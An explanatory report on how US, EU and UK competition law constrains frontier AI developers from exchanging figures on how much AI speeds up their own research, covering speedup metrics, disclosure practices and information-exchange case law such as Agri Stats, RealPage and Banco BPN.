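# Antitrust limits on rival AI developers sharing research speedup information

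## What is research speedup information, and why is it hard to share?

Research speedup information is any figure or statement about how much AI tools accelerate or automate a developer's own AI research. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies now use their own models to write research code, run experiments and analyse results, and the resulting models help build the next ones. Governments and outside researchers want to know how much faster this cycle has become, but only the developers hold the data. Because the developers compete with one another, publishing a figure may help a rival catch up, and antitrust (competition) law limits what they may tell each other.

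### Kinds of speedup figure

The simplest kind is a staff estimate, in which a developer asks its researchers how much time AI saves them. Such surveys are inexpensive, but they give weak evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report and found that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the questions' level of detail and framing. Its own earlier research had also found that well-calibrated answers to surveys like this are hard to get.

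Other figures come from a company's logs, such as the share of new code that AI writes and the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own, and a developer can count every eight hours of agent running time as one workday. Both figures measure activity, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful still raises the ratio.

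*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics, several of which measure results or spending rather than activity. Compute efficiency is the yearly fall in the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model needs half as much computing this year to reach last year's benchmark score, efficiency has doubled. The compute split is how a developer divides its computing power among research activities, and a shift towards running its own models internally may indicate automation. Capital share is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. A developer that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on other research costs has a capital share of 80%. This percentage rises when agents replace researchers, but it also rises when chips become more expensive, so a rise alone is weak evidence of automation.

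Research speedup information also includes forecasts of automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), for example, says the company is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why a faster task does not mean equally faster progress

Suppose researchers spend four weeks of a ten-week project writing code and six waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. If AI tools make the coding four times as fast, coding takes one week and the project takes seven, so the whole project goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the six weeks of waiting would remain, so the project could go at most about 1.7 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law: if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

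In practice nobody knows *p* very well, and experts differ considerably on how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain among staff who used the model Claude Mythos, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speedup of research labour would be enough. If that guess is right, the fourfold gain means that progress has nearly doubled, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies only a modest speedup.

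OpenAI similarly warns that it expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many bottlenecks. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably in that time.

One way around the problem is to measure the models that the research produces. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and interviews. METR found that, on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending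 on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The size and cause of the acceleration are therefore still open to dispute, but measuring results comes much closer to what outsiders want to know than counting agent hours does.

### What developers already publish

Developers have become fairly open with headline figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* published previously unreported internal data. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI released its September figures hoping to encourage a norm of disclosure, on the same weekend that its chief scientist called for the industry to slow down. The most recent numbers are in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report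 from the safety organisation Apollo Research, and *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026), which covers OpenAI's follow-up report of 18 November.

| Developer | Measure | Earlier figure (2026) | Latest figure (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that its model Claude wrote | – | over 90% (November) | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Pistillo and colleagues |
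| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 (November report) | OpenAI; Pistillo and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) | OpenAI; The Rundown AI |
| OpenAI | Agents' success on delegated tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | The Rundown AI |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | The Rundown AI |

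The rows measure different things, so Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% don't show which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic's figure is the share of work that Claude "leads," meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. That share is weighted by the human time each task would take and is based partly on ratings that Claude produced. OpenAI's figure is the success rate on tasks its researchers chose to delegate, and they changed what they delegated between March and October.

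Some of the measures are also becoming less informative. Once Claude writes over 90% of the merged code, that share has little room to rise further. Pistillo and colleagues object that counts of code and agent workdays reward quantity over quality and have reached their ceiling or soon will.

### Who wants comparable figures

Governments are the most obvious users. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics", which leaves officials unable to judge how much of its research any one company has handed over to AI agents. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body, to set up a task force to write a common standard. Officials could then use the resulting disclosures to draw up contingency plans for AI emergencies or decide when an emergency order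 is justified. Chan and colleagues add that the information could inform more routine decisions, such as what companies should have to report and whether the law should require a minimum of human involvement in AI research.

Developers need speedup figures to apply their own safety rules. Anthropic, for example, has set an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the way speedup is defined can affect the decision.

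OpenAI also wants shared standards of measurement, and has said that the law should require it and other companies to track their progress publicly. It says it must balance openness against protecting security and proprietary information. Comparable figures need common definitions, and the people best able to write them work for competing companies. Agreeing on how to count an agent workday falls far short of exchanging the counts, but it still requires rivals to talk to each other.

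### The competition law obstacle

In competition law, information exchange is the passing of business information between competitors, directly or through a third party. Some of it is harmless, but lawyers worry about competitively sensitive information, which is non-public information that would reduce rivals' uncertainty about how a firm will compete. For example, a company may rush or cut its prices if it knows its rivals are about to release a much better model, but can ease off if it knows they are stuck. The danger is collusion, in which competitors act together, openly or tacitly, to compete less hard than each would alone.

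The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Nearly every business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. The European counterpart, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, forbids agreements between companies, decisions by associations of companies, and concerted practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Because the article covers decisions by associations, an industry body's own rules could come under it if developers shared speedup figures through that body.

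Both provisions apply to joint conduct. If OpenAI decides alone to publish its ratio of agent to human workdays, and Anthropic decides alone to publish something in return, Section 1 does not apply because each acted independently. If the research heads of the two companies arrange to send each other monthly figures, they have an agreement, even if they signed nothing, because a court can infer an agreement from how the parties behaved. The court must still decide whether the agreement restrains competition unreasonably.

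US courts have two main ways of judging whether an agreement breaks antitrust law. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of actual harm. The standard example is price fixing, where a plaintiff who proves the agreement does not have to show that prices rose, and the defendants cannot argue that their prices were fair. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first show harm. The defendants can then point to benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved them. An exchange of information without a price-fixing agreement usually falls under the rule of reason. That helps the defendants, but such cases are long and expensive even for the side that wins. EU law similarly distinguishes restrictions "by object", which are harmful enough by nature that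 nobody has to prove their effects, from restrictions "by effect", where the effects must be proved.

In the United States, the Department of Justice can sue under the Sherman Act and prosecute the worst violations as crimes. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, and state attorneys general can sue too. So can private parties whose business or property the violation has harmed, which might include customers who overpaid for access to an AI model. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their proven loss (treble damages) plus their legal costs. If customers proved that an unlawful exchange of information had cost them $200 million, the judgment would be $600 million, and they could collect all of it from any one of the companies involved. In the EU, private claimants recover only their actual loss with interest, but the European Commission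 can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

With sums like these at stake, even a small chance of losing may keep a company's lawyers cautious. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter developers from working together on safety even where their fears have little basis in law. He notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Speedup figures are a harder case than most of the collaboration he discusses, such as joint testing of models for dangerous behaviour, because figures that help officials judge how close a company is to automating its research also help competitors predict how soon its next model will arrive.

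### Proprietary cost

Proprietary cost is the loss a firm suffers because rivals can use what it discloses. A developer would bear this loss even in a country with no competition law.

METR ran into this problem at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from the October assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders largely have to trust that explanation, since a company might also want to hide embarrassing information. But the motive is believable, because Pistillo and colleagues quote developers who expect an early advantage to compound into a lasting lead once models help build their successors. A company that believes this has good reason to guard any hint about what works.

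METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, but apparently not the supporting detail that readers need to check them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. The public wording was compatible with the private estimate but left readers with a noticeably different impression.

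Removing the legal risk of sharing speedup figures can leave the competitive harm unchanged. If Congress exempted these exchanges from antitrust law, nobody could bring an antitrust suit against Anthropic for sending its figures to OpenAI, but Anthropic would still not want OpenAI to have them. Independent publication avoids an agreement between rivals but gives all of them the figures. Confidential reports to a government keep the figures from competitors, but the public sees only what officials choose to release.

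Pooled reporting is meant to address both problems. Several developers give their figures to one collector, which releases only combined results. Similarly, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems, possibly with industry-wide aggregates. The collector could also be private, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body through which several frontier developers share safety and security information. But there are few frontier developers, and each knows its own number, so an average may help them estimate one another's figures. Blurring the average enough to protect everyone may make it useless to the officials who asked for it. The question is whether any pool, under any collector, can produce useful figures while keeping both the antitrust risk and the proprietary cost low enough for developers to join.

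## When does US antitrust law forbid rivals to exchange information?

US law has no general ban on competitors exchanging information, but a pool of speedup figures could expose its members to liability under Section 1 of the Sherman Act in two ways. A plaintiff could use the pool as evidence of a hidden agreement to fix prices or limit output. The plaintiff could also challenge the pool itself, arguing that an agreement to exchange information can unreasonably restrain trade even if nobody agreed on a price.

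### What a plaintiff must prove

Suppose four developers tell each other every month what they plan to charge for access to their models, and all four then raise prices by 10% in the same week. To win the hidden-agreement claim, the plaintiff must prove that they agreed on the increase. Matching prices alone are not enough proof, because companies in a small market watch each other and each may have decided alone to follow the leader. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. The monthly messages would be one plus factor, and so would evidence that the increase made no commercial sense for any developer unless the others raised prices too. Once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the per se rule applies, as it does to an agreement to limit output.

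If the plaintiff attacks the exchange itself, the only agreement it must prove is the one to exchange information, which is usually much easier. But the rule of reason then applies, so the plaintiff must also show harm to competition. Direct evidence might be that prices fell when the exchange stopped. Indirect evidence would be that the four developers together have enough of the market to influence prices, and that this kind of exchange is likely to weaken competition. Under either claim, a private plaintiff who wants damages must also show that the violation caused its own loss.

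Plaintiffs can bring both claims together. In a case over turkey prices, buyers accused producers of conspiring to restrict supply, a per se claim, and of conspiring to exchange sensitive information, a rule of reason claim. The Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) in that case sets out the two claims separately. *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls a standalone information exchange claim a rare theory for government agencies to pursue.

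### The Supreme Court cases, 1921 to 1978

The earliest major case is *American Column and Lumber* (1921). An association whose members cut about a third of the country's hardwood ran the Open Competition Plan. Members sent the association daily copies of their orders, with prices and buyers' names, and regular reports of their production and stock. The association sent all members a weekly digest of sales, and its manager of statistics used bulletins and meetings to warn them against producing too much. Hardwood prices rose steeply in 1919. The Supreme Court found that the members had combined to restrict output and raise prices, although none had promised to charge a set price or cut production. It said that "genuine competitors" do not send their rivals such minute details of their business. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that the plan was open, bound nobody and helped small mills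 understand their market.

Four years later, in two decisions issued on the same day, the Court allowed rivals to exchange information. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), 22 companies that made most of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring shared average costs, freight rates, stocks and the prices of past sales. Their reports did not link the figures to individual companies, and the association also gave the statistics to the trade press and the government. The members met regularly, but the government had no proof that they discussed future prices. The Court held that companies may openly gather and share this kind of information if they do not try to reach an agreement on prices or production.

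In *Cement Manufacturers* (1925), the Court allowed cement companies to exchange more sensitive information, including details that identified customers, because they had a legitimate reason to protect themselves from fraud. The companies gave builders contracts that fixed the price of cement for a particular job but did not oblige the builder to take it. When prices rose, some builders signed contracts with several suppliers for the same job, collected far more cement than the job needed and used the surplus elsewhere. The suppliers exchanged details of these contracts to catch these builders. AI developers could cite the case to argue that a good purpose counts in their favour, but the cement companies needed those exact details to detect the fraud. A developer would have to explain why its competitors, and not just officials, need the figures for the safety purpose.

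In *Container Corporation* (1969), the exchange was much less organised. Eighteen companies shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the south-eastern United States. When one of them asked another for the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, it usually got an answer, and the company that answered expected the same in return. They had no association and no written plan. The Court found that this expectation was enough to make the exchange a joint act. It held the exchange unlawful because, in a market with few sellers and a standard product, sharing prices had kept them from falling as far as they otherwise would have. Three justices dissented, arguing that prices were falling, new companies were entering the market, and the government had not proved any effect on prices.

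*Container* left lawyers unsure whether exchanging prices was now illegal per se. In *Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said it was not. Plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check the discounts customers said rivals had offered them, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. The Court ruled that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent, and that the trial judge was wrong to let jurors presume intent from an effect on prices. It added that exchanges of information can make markets more efficient, so courts must look at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It warned that exchanges of current prices have the greatest potential to do harm.

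### The factors in *Todd v. Exxon*

The decision that lawyers now use most to apply *Gypsum* is *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), from the federal appeals court in New York. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued fourteen oil and petrochemical companies for exchanging detailed salary data on their managerial, professional and technical staff. She did not claim that they had agreed on what to pay. Her case was that the exchange itself had held salaries down. A lower court dismissed it, and the appeals court revived it in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, later a Supreme Court justice. The court did not decide whether the companies had broken the law, only that her allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. It considered these factors:

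- Market structure. An exchange is more dangerous when a few companies hold most of the market and deal in much the same thing. Todd alleged that the fourteen had 80–90% of the industry's revenue. Jobs at different oil companies are not identical, but the companies had worked out how to match them so that they could compare salaries.
- Age of the data. Current figures and plans reveal more about what a rival will do next than old figures do. The companies allegedly shared current salaries and future salary budgets.
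- Specificity. Figures that a reader can trace to one company are riskier than broad averages. The surveys included averages for groups of as few as three companies.
- Public availability. Published data can help customers or workers as well as competitors. Employees could not see the oil companies' surveys, so they could not use them to bargain or to look for a better-paid job.
- Meetings about the data. The companies allegedly met several times a year to discuss the results, which suggested that they meant to use them in setting pay.

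The job-matching point is a problem for people who want a common standard for speedup figures. OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things, which limits what each can learn from the other's number. A shared definition would make the figures more useful to both governments and rivals.

### How a third party can join rivals in one conspiracy

Competitors often give their data to a consultant or trade association and never contact each other directly, but they may still be in one conspiracy. Lawyers call this arrangement hub and spoke. The collector is the hub, its separate agreements with the companies are the spokes, and an agreement among the companies themselves is the rim. Without a rim, the plaintiff has only separate dealings between each company and the collector.

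A plaintiff can prove the rim, meaning the agreement among the rivals themselves, without showing that they spoke to each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. It demanded, among other things, that they impose a minimum ticket price on later showings of their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that it could be enough that each distributor knew the plan needed joint action and went along with it. In *Toys "R" Us* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a similar finding against a retailer that had persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouses. Several toy makers had agreed only on condition that their competitors did the same.

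The government made a comparable allegation against Agri Stats, a company that collects data from meat processors and sends them comparative reports. According to the complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), Tyson held back data on some of its pork plants until Agri Stats promised to get Tyson's competitors JBS and Hormel "completely onboard as well". Agri Stats also had a "give-to-get" policy that required processors to contribute complete data to receive reports. Processors checked the lists of participants and complained when a competitor was missing.

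Developers pooling speedup figures would probably want similar terms. Each might insist that the others report too, so that no competitor receives the results without contributing. That condition, though sensible, is evidence that the developers agreed with one another as well as with the collector. Using a neutral collector therefore does not remove the agreement, and the legal question becomes whether the exchange is reasonable.

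### Agri Stats

The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023 over its reports to chicken, pork and turkey processors, and six states joined the case. Agri Stats took price, cost and production figures directly from the processors' accounting systems, audited them, converted them into common categories and sent back reports. The weekly reports used data 6 to 13 days old. They often named the participants and ranked the reader against them. A processor might learn that its chicken breasts were the second cheapest of six, and how much more it would earn by charging the national average. It could then raise its price with little fear of losing buyers, because they had few cheaper options. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to restaurants and grocers.

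The reports also covered production. In 2009, the head of the chicken company Sanderson Farms told investors there was no reason to increase output, because Agri Stats data showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". AI developers might react the same way if they learned that no competitor's research was speeding up.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) presents evidence of harm from its economic expert, Marc Rysman. He found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats marked as low as to cut one it marked as high. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. Rysman estimated that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after accounting for other causes. These are upper estimates from the government's own expert, and no trial in the case has tested them. But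 the findings are hard to dismiss because they cover several products and all suggest that the reports raised prices.

The court refused in February 2026 to decide the case in Agri Stats' favour without a trial, and the two sides announced a settlement on 7 May. Its main terms are:

- Agri Stats must stop its sales reports and may not share non-public prices among processors.
- It can report most production, cost and labour data only as industry averages or averages by quartile, without saying who took part or how many did.
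- A statistic that covers at least half of a segment's sales must include at least three processors, none with more than 70% of the data. Shares of 60%, 25% and 15% would pass, while 75%, 15% and 10% would fail.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflects a production decision must come out at least 90 days after the decision. February's figures, for example, cannot appear before 1 April.
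- Agri Stats must offer most of its reports for sale to anyone interested, on reasonable terms.

Express Markets, a subsidiary that sells less detailed price reports to any buyer, can continue operating. Any new product category in its reports must include data from at least five processors, none of which may account for more than 50% of sales.

On 18 May the court entered an interim order requiring Agri Stats to follow these terms. The final judgment needs separate approval after a public comment period. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) calls the settlement "a slap on the wrist" for an entrenched cartel. For other industries, the settlement's main drawback is that it leaves no verdict on how far the law goes.

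Private suits have continued separately. On 1 September, a judge gave final approval to a settlement between Agri Stats and chicken consumers that involved changes in conduct but no cash (Vickers, *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*, 2026). In the turkey case, another judge in October let some buyers take certain claims against Tyson and one other company to trial but ended the case against other defendants (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*). On 26 November, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported final approval of about $90 million in settlements involving six turkey producers. Companies evidently pay large sums to settle these cases even when they might have won.

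### The Justice Department's position on averages

The department has also been trying to influence private lawsuits by filing statements of interest, briefs in which the government tells the judge how it reads the law. In early 2026 the department filed two about benchmarking services, which let companies compare themselves with their industry. The first, on 27 February, concerned makers of frozen potato products who shared data through a service called PotatoTrack. The second, on 25 March, was in the turkey case.

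In the turkey brief, the Justice Department rejected the defendants' arguments that exchanges of sensitive information are "presumptively lawful", that an exchange can harm competition only if it contains individual companies' data, and that plaintiffs need a statistical study showing that prices rose across the market. In the potato case, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) explains, the department argued that sharing information in the expectation of getting some back can be a joint act, whether or not a third party handles the data. It also argued that aggregated information about the past can do harm.

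Pooled reporting depends on averages being safer to share than individual figures, and they usually are. *Maple Flooring* remains good law, and the Justice Department itself allowed Agri Stats to go on publishing industry averages. But the department denies that averaging is a defence in itself. That seems right, especially in a small industry, where an average can reveal a lot about each member. In the frozen potato market, for example, four companies hold nearly 98% of the market, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Cohen Milstein.

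Neither brief binds a court, and the department took no position on who should win. The potato case is at an earlier stage than the turkey case, and the February brief is the latest milestone Cohen Milstein lists.

### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged that the software helped competing landlords keep rents up by using their private data. Under a settlement filed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models only on data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from leases still in effect, according to the Justice Department (2025). REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* adds that the models may not estimate the effect of location on rents for any area smaller than a state. RealPage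 denies wrongdoing and defends its past use of aggregated and anonymised data.

The court had apparently not entered RealPage's final judgment by 6 July 2026. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge, a landlord in the same case, was filed that day and refers to the entry of RealPage's judgment as a future event. The Willow Bridge terms define competitively sensitive information to include past, present and future data about a property, even when combined with data from other properties, if someone could reasonably use it to work out current or future rents. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports a final judgment in June under which LivCor, another landlord defendant that settled, pays nine states $7 million.

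The delay is longer for rents (12 months) than for meat (45 days) because meat prices change from week to week, while a lease often runs for a year. Last winter's rents may therefore still be a good guide to this summer's. The Justice Department makes the same point about contracts that come up for renewal only once or twice a year. For speedup figures, the delay would have to depend on how long a figure helps a rival predict a developer's next move.

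### A checklist for speedup figures

The *Todd* factors and the later cases together give a list of questions to ask about any proposed exchange, and no single answer decides a case.

| Question | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is the market? | Many companies, none dominant | A few companies with most of the market |
| What can rivals learn? | Little about prices, output or plans | Current or planned prices, output or strategy |
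| How old is the information? | Too old to guide a decision | Current, or about the future |
| How specific is it? | Broad averages that nobody can trace to a company | Company figures, or averages of two or three companies |
| Who else can see it? | The public or customers | Only competitors |
| Do the companies discuss it? | No meetings about the figures | Regular meetings on what the figures mean and how to respond |
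| What does the collector do? | Compiles the results and gives no commercial advice | Recruits rivals on condition that others join, or advises them how to use the data |
| How far do rivals trust the figures? | Rough and unverified | Audited and in a common format |
| Why exchange it? | A real benefit that requires this information | No clear benefit, or one that less information would achieve |

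The row on trust points to a conflict over research speedup information. Governments want audited figures because developers could easily make themselves look better than they are. But the Justice Department counts reliability as a risk, since competitors can act more confidently on numbers they believe. A pool could reduce the conflict by having someone verify the individual figures and then publishing only a broad or delayed result.

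The numbers in the Agri Stats and RealPage settlements are useful reference points but not general rules. The two companies accepted these terms to end lawsuits, and the government insisted on some of them because of what the companies had allegedly done. A pool of three developers that copied the Agri Stats limits would have no guarantee of avoiding antitrust liability.

### What is unsettled

Nearly all the cases concern prices, output or wages. An exception is the government's 1969 suit accusing US carmakers of agreeing to hold back smog controls, which ended in a settlement. Courts have said little about exchanging research productivity figures, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about how to classify them. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* expects "non-economic data" to raise few concerns. But a figure showing that a developer's research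 now goes twice as fast is hard to call non-economic, because it gives some indication of the developer's costs and of when its next product may arrive.

The Agri Stats case offers the best support for a claim about research. The Justice Department argued in that case that sharing information can reveal efficient methods to competitors, and that companies have less reason to invest in innovation if others can quickly copy them. But the argument concerned meat processing, the case never reached trial, and a bare speedup figure reveals much less than a method does. A figure broken down by research activity might reveal considerably more than a bare one.

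Companies also have little official guidance, since the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The American Action Forum wants new guidance to say how old data should be, how many companies should contribute and what a third-party collector may do with individual figures. Even with such guidance, a plaintiff who challenged a speedup pool under the rule of reason would have trouble proving harm. Turkey buyers can compare the prices they paid before and after an exchange ended, but customers of AI developers would have to show that a better or cheaper model would have reached them sooner if the developers had known less about each other's research.

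## How do EU and UK competition law treat information exchange?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, but they all sell their models in Europe. Article 101 applies to conduct that restricts competition in the EU, even if it took place in California. The UK has a very similar rule, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998. Both can prohibit exchanges of information that would probably be lawful in the United States, because a competition authority does not always have to prove that the companies agreed on anything or that anyone suffered harm.

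### How a company can break the rules without an agreement

Under EU law, each company must decide independently how it will compete. A developer may study and respond to a rival's published results, but it may not tell rivals what it plans to do, or try to influence their plans, if the object or effect is to replace normal competition.

The concept of a concerted practice extends this rule to contacts that never led to an agreement. Under the European Court of Justice's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the companies must have coordinated in some way and then acted on the market, and the coordination must have influenced what they did. That influence is often hard to prove, since few managers write down that they changed a plan because of something a competitor said. The Court therefore lets an authority presume that a company that took part and stayed in the market used what it learned, unless the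 company proves otherwise.

A company that receives a rival's information and stays silent remains exposed to liability, because it is difficult to prove that nobody used the information. The safest response is to object at once. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) advise companies to refuse clearly to discuss the subject, have the objection recorded in the minutes, and leave if the discussion continues. A company can also report the disclosure to the authorities.

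The authority must also show that the practice restricts competition by object or by effect. Even then, Article 101(3) exempts the practice if the companies prove that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable to achieving them, and that the companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

### Four leading judgments

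The European Court of Justice's 1998 judgment in *John Deere Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* concerned eight tractor makers with 87–88% of the UK market. Buyers had to register new tractors with the government, which passed details from the registration forms to a data company. The company then sent the tractor makers reports on one another's sales and on sales by dealers. In a territory with fewer than ten sales in the period, a manufacturer could identify its rivals' sales from the dealer data.

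The reports contained no prices, and the Court judged the scheme by its effect on competition, not its object. The Commission had found no actual effect, but the Court held that potential effects were enough and upheld the ban. It reasoned that the scheme reduced uncertainty in a highly concentrated market because the main suppliers exchanged business secrets systematically and at short intervals, and kept the information from other suppliers and from customers. A speedup pool could be similar, with a few large members, an outside collector and figures about the past. Publishing the results to everyone and reporting less often would remove two of the features that concerned the Court.

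*Asnef-Equifax* (2006) was more favourable to sharing. Spanish lenders pooled information about borrowers' debts and missed payments in a credit register. The Court held that such a register did not have the object of restricting competition, since it helped lenders judge risk and could make it easier for new lenders to enter the market. Its effects depended on the circumstances, and the Court was willing to accept a register if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify one another from the data, and all lenders could use it on equal terms. Developers could cite the case to defend a pool with a useful purpose, but a speedup pool would share facts about the competitors themselves rather than their customers, and would do so in a concentrated market.

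*T-Mobile* began with a single meeting on 13 June 2001. The Netherlands had five mobile networks, and a sixth was unlikely because the government had issued no more licences. Representatives of the networks discussed cutting, from about 1 September, the standard payments they made to dealers for signing up customers to monthly contracts. The Dutch authority fined all five companies. In court, the networks argued that one meeting was too little to support the presumption, and Vodafone argued that market conditions would have forced the cut anyway. The Dutch court also doubted whether an exchange about dealers' pay, which is not a consumer price, could be a restriction by object.

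The European Court of Justice held that an exchange has an anti-competitive object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of changes the companies will make in their conduct. One meeting can be enough when the companies need to coordinate only one change. The Court left the Dutch court to apply the test to the facts. The US law firm Foley & Lardner suggests that this may be a bad case that made bad law. However, the networks had discussed a specific cut due on a specific date. A vaguer conversation in a less settled market would be harder to condemn under the same test.

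In *Banco BPN* (2024), the European Court of Justice considered whether an information exchange can be a restriction by object when it is not part of a wider cartel. The Portuguese authority had fined 14 lenders, including the country's six largest, a total of €225 million for an exchange that lasted more than ten years (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-298/22*, 2024). Every month, the lenders told one another their current and future credit spreads (the margins they add to a loan's base interest rate), their risk criteria and their individual lending volumes, according to Wingerter's *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung* (2024). The markets were concentrated and hard to enter. The Court held that such an exchange is a restriction by object, at least where it covers the spreads that lenders intend to charge in future, but left the final decision to the Portuguese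 court.

A commentary on LexBlog calls the ruling a turning point, because the Court had for several years limited restrictions by object to conduct that clearly harms competition. Murray (2024), in *Standalone Information Exchange*, asks how far the ruling extends to less familiar settings, such as labour markets. AI research is even less familiar. Authorities have almost no experience of how AI developers act when they know each other's research speed, whereas they have long experience of banks knowing each other's future margins.

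The judgment also has limits. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Lenders Beware* notes that companies do not infringe the rules by exchanging only what national law requires them to, and that sharing only backward-looking information will generally be lawful. Relying too heavily on the second point would be risky for developers, since the tractor makers' reports were about past sales.

### The tests in the Commission's guidelines

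The guidelines do not bind the EU courts, but they show how the Commission is likely to approach a case. Its basic test for sensitive information is whether a company in a competitive market would want to protect it. Prices generally qualify. Costs, capacity, production, plans to enter or leave a market and other important parts of a company's strategy may qualify. General industry news, public policy and non-confidential technical matters, such as safety standards, usually do not. Under the same approach, two developers could discuss whether AI agents suit a certain kind of task, but not either developer's plans to adopt them.

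The Commission's rule of thumb is that data become historical when they are several times older than the industry's usual contract or pricing cycle, but no fixed age makes information safe to share. If companies set new prices every three months, last quarter's figures are recent, while figures from two years ago are probably historical. In some past cases the Commission accepted company data more than a year old as historical. It also considers how far back companies look when they make decisions, so a figure from last year could still be sensitive if developers use such figures to plan next year's computing budget.

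Combining data from several companies reduces the risk if nobody can trace the results to any one of them. The Commission thinks such exchanges are unlikely to restrict competition unless the participants are a fairly small number of companies with a large share of the market. That exception describes frontier AI quite well, so a speedup pool could still be risky even if it combined the data. The risk is also higher when exchanges are frequent, or when the market has barriers to entry, similar companies, or stable supply and demand.

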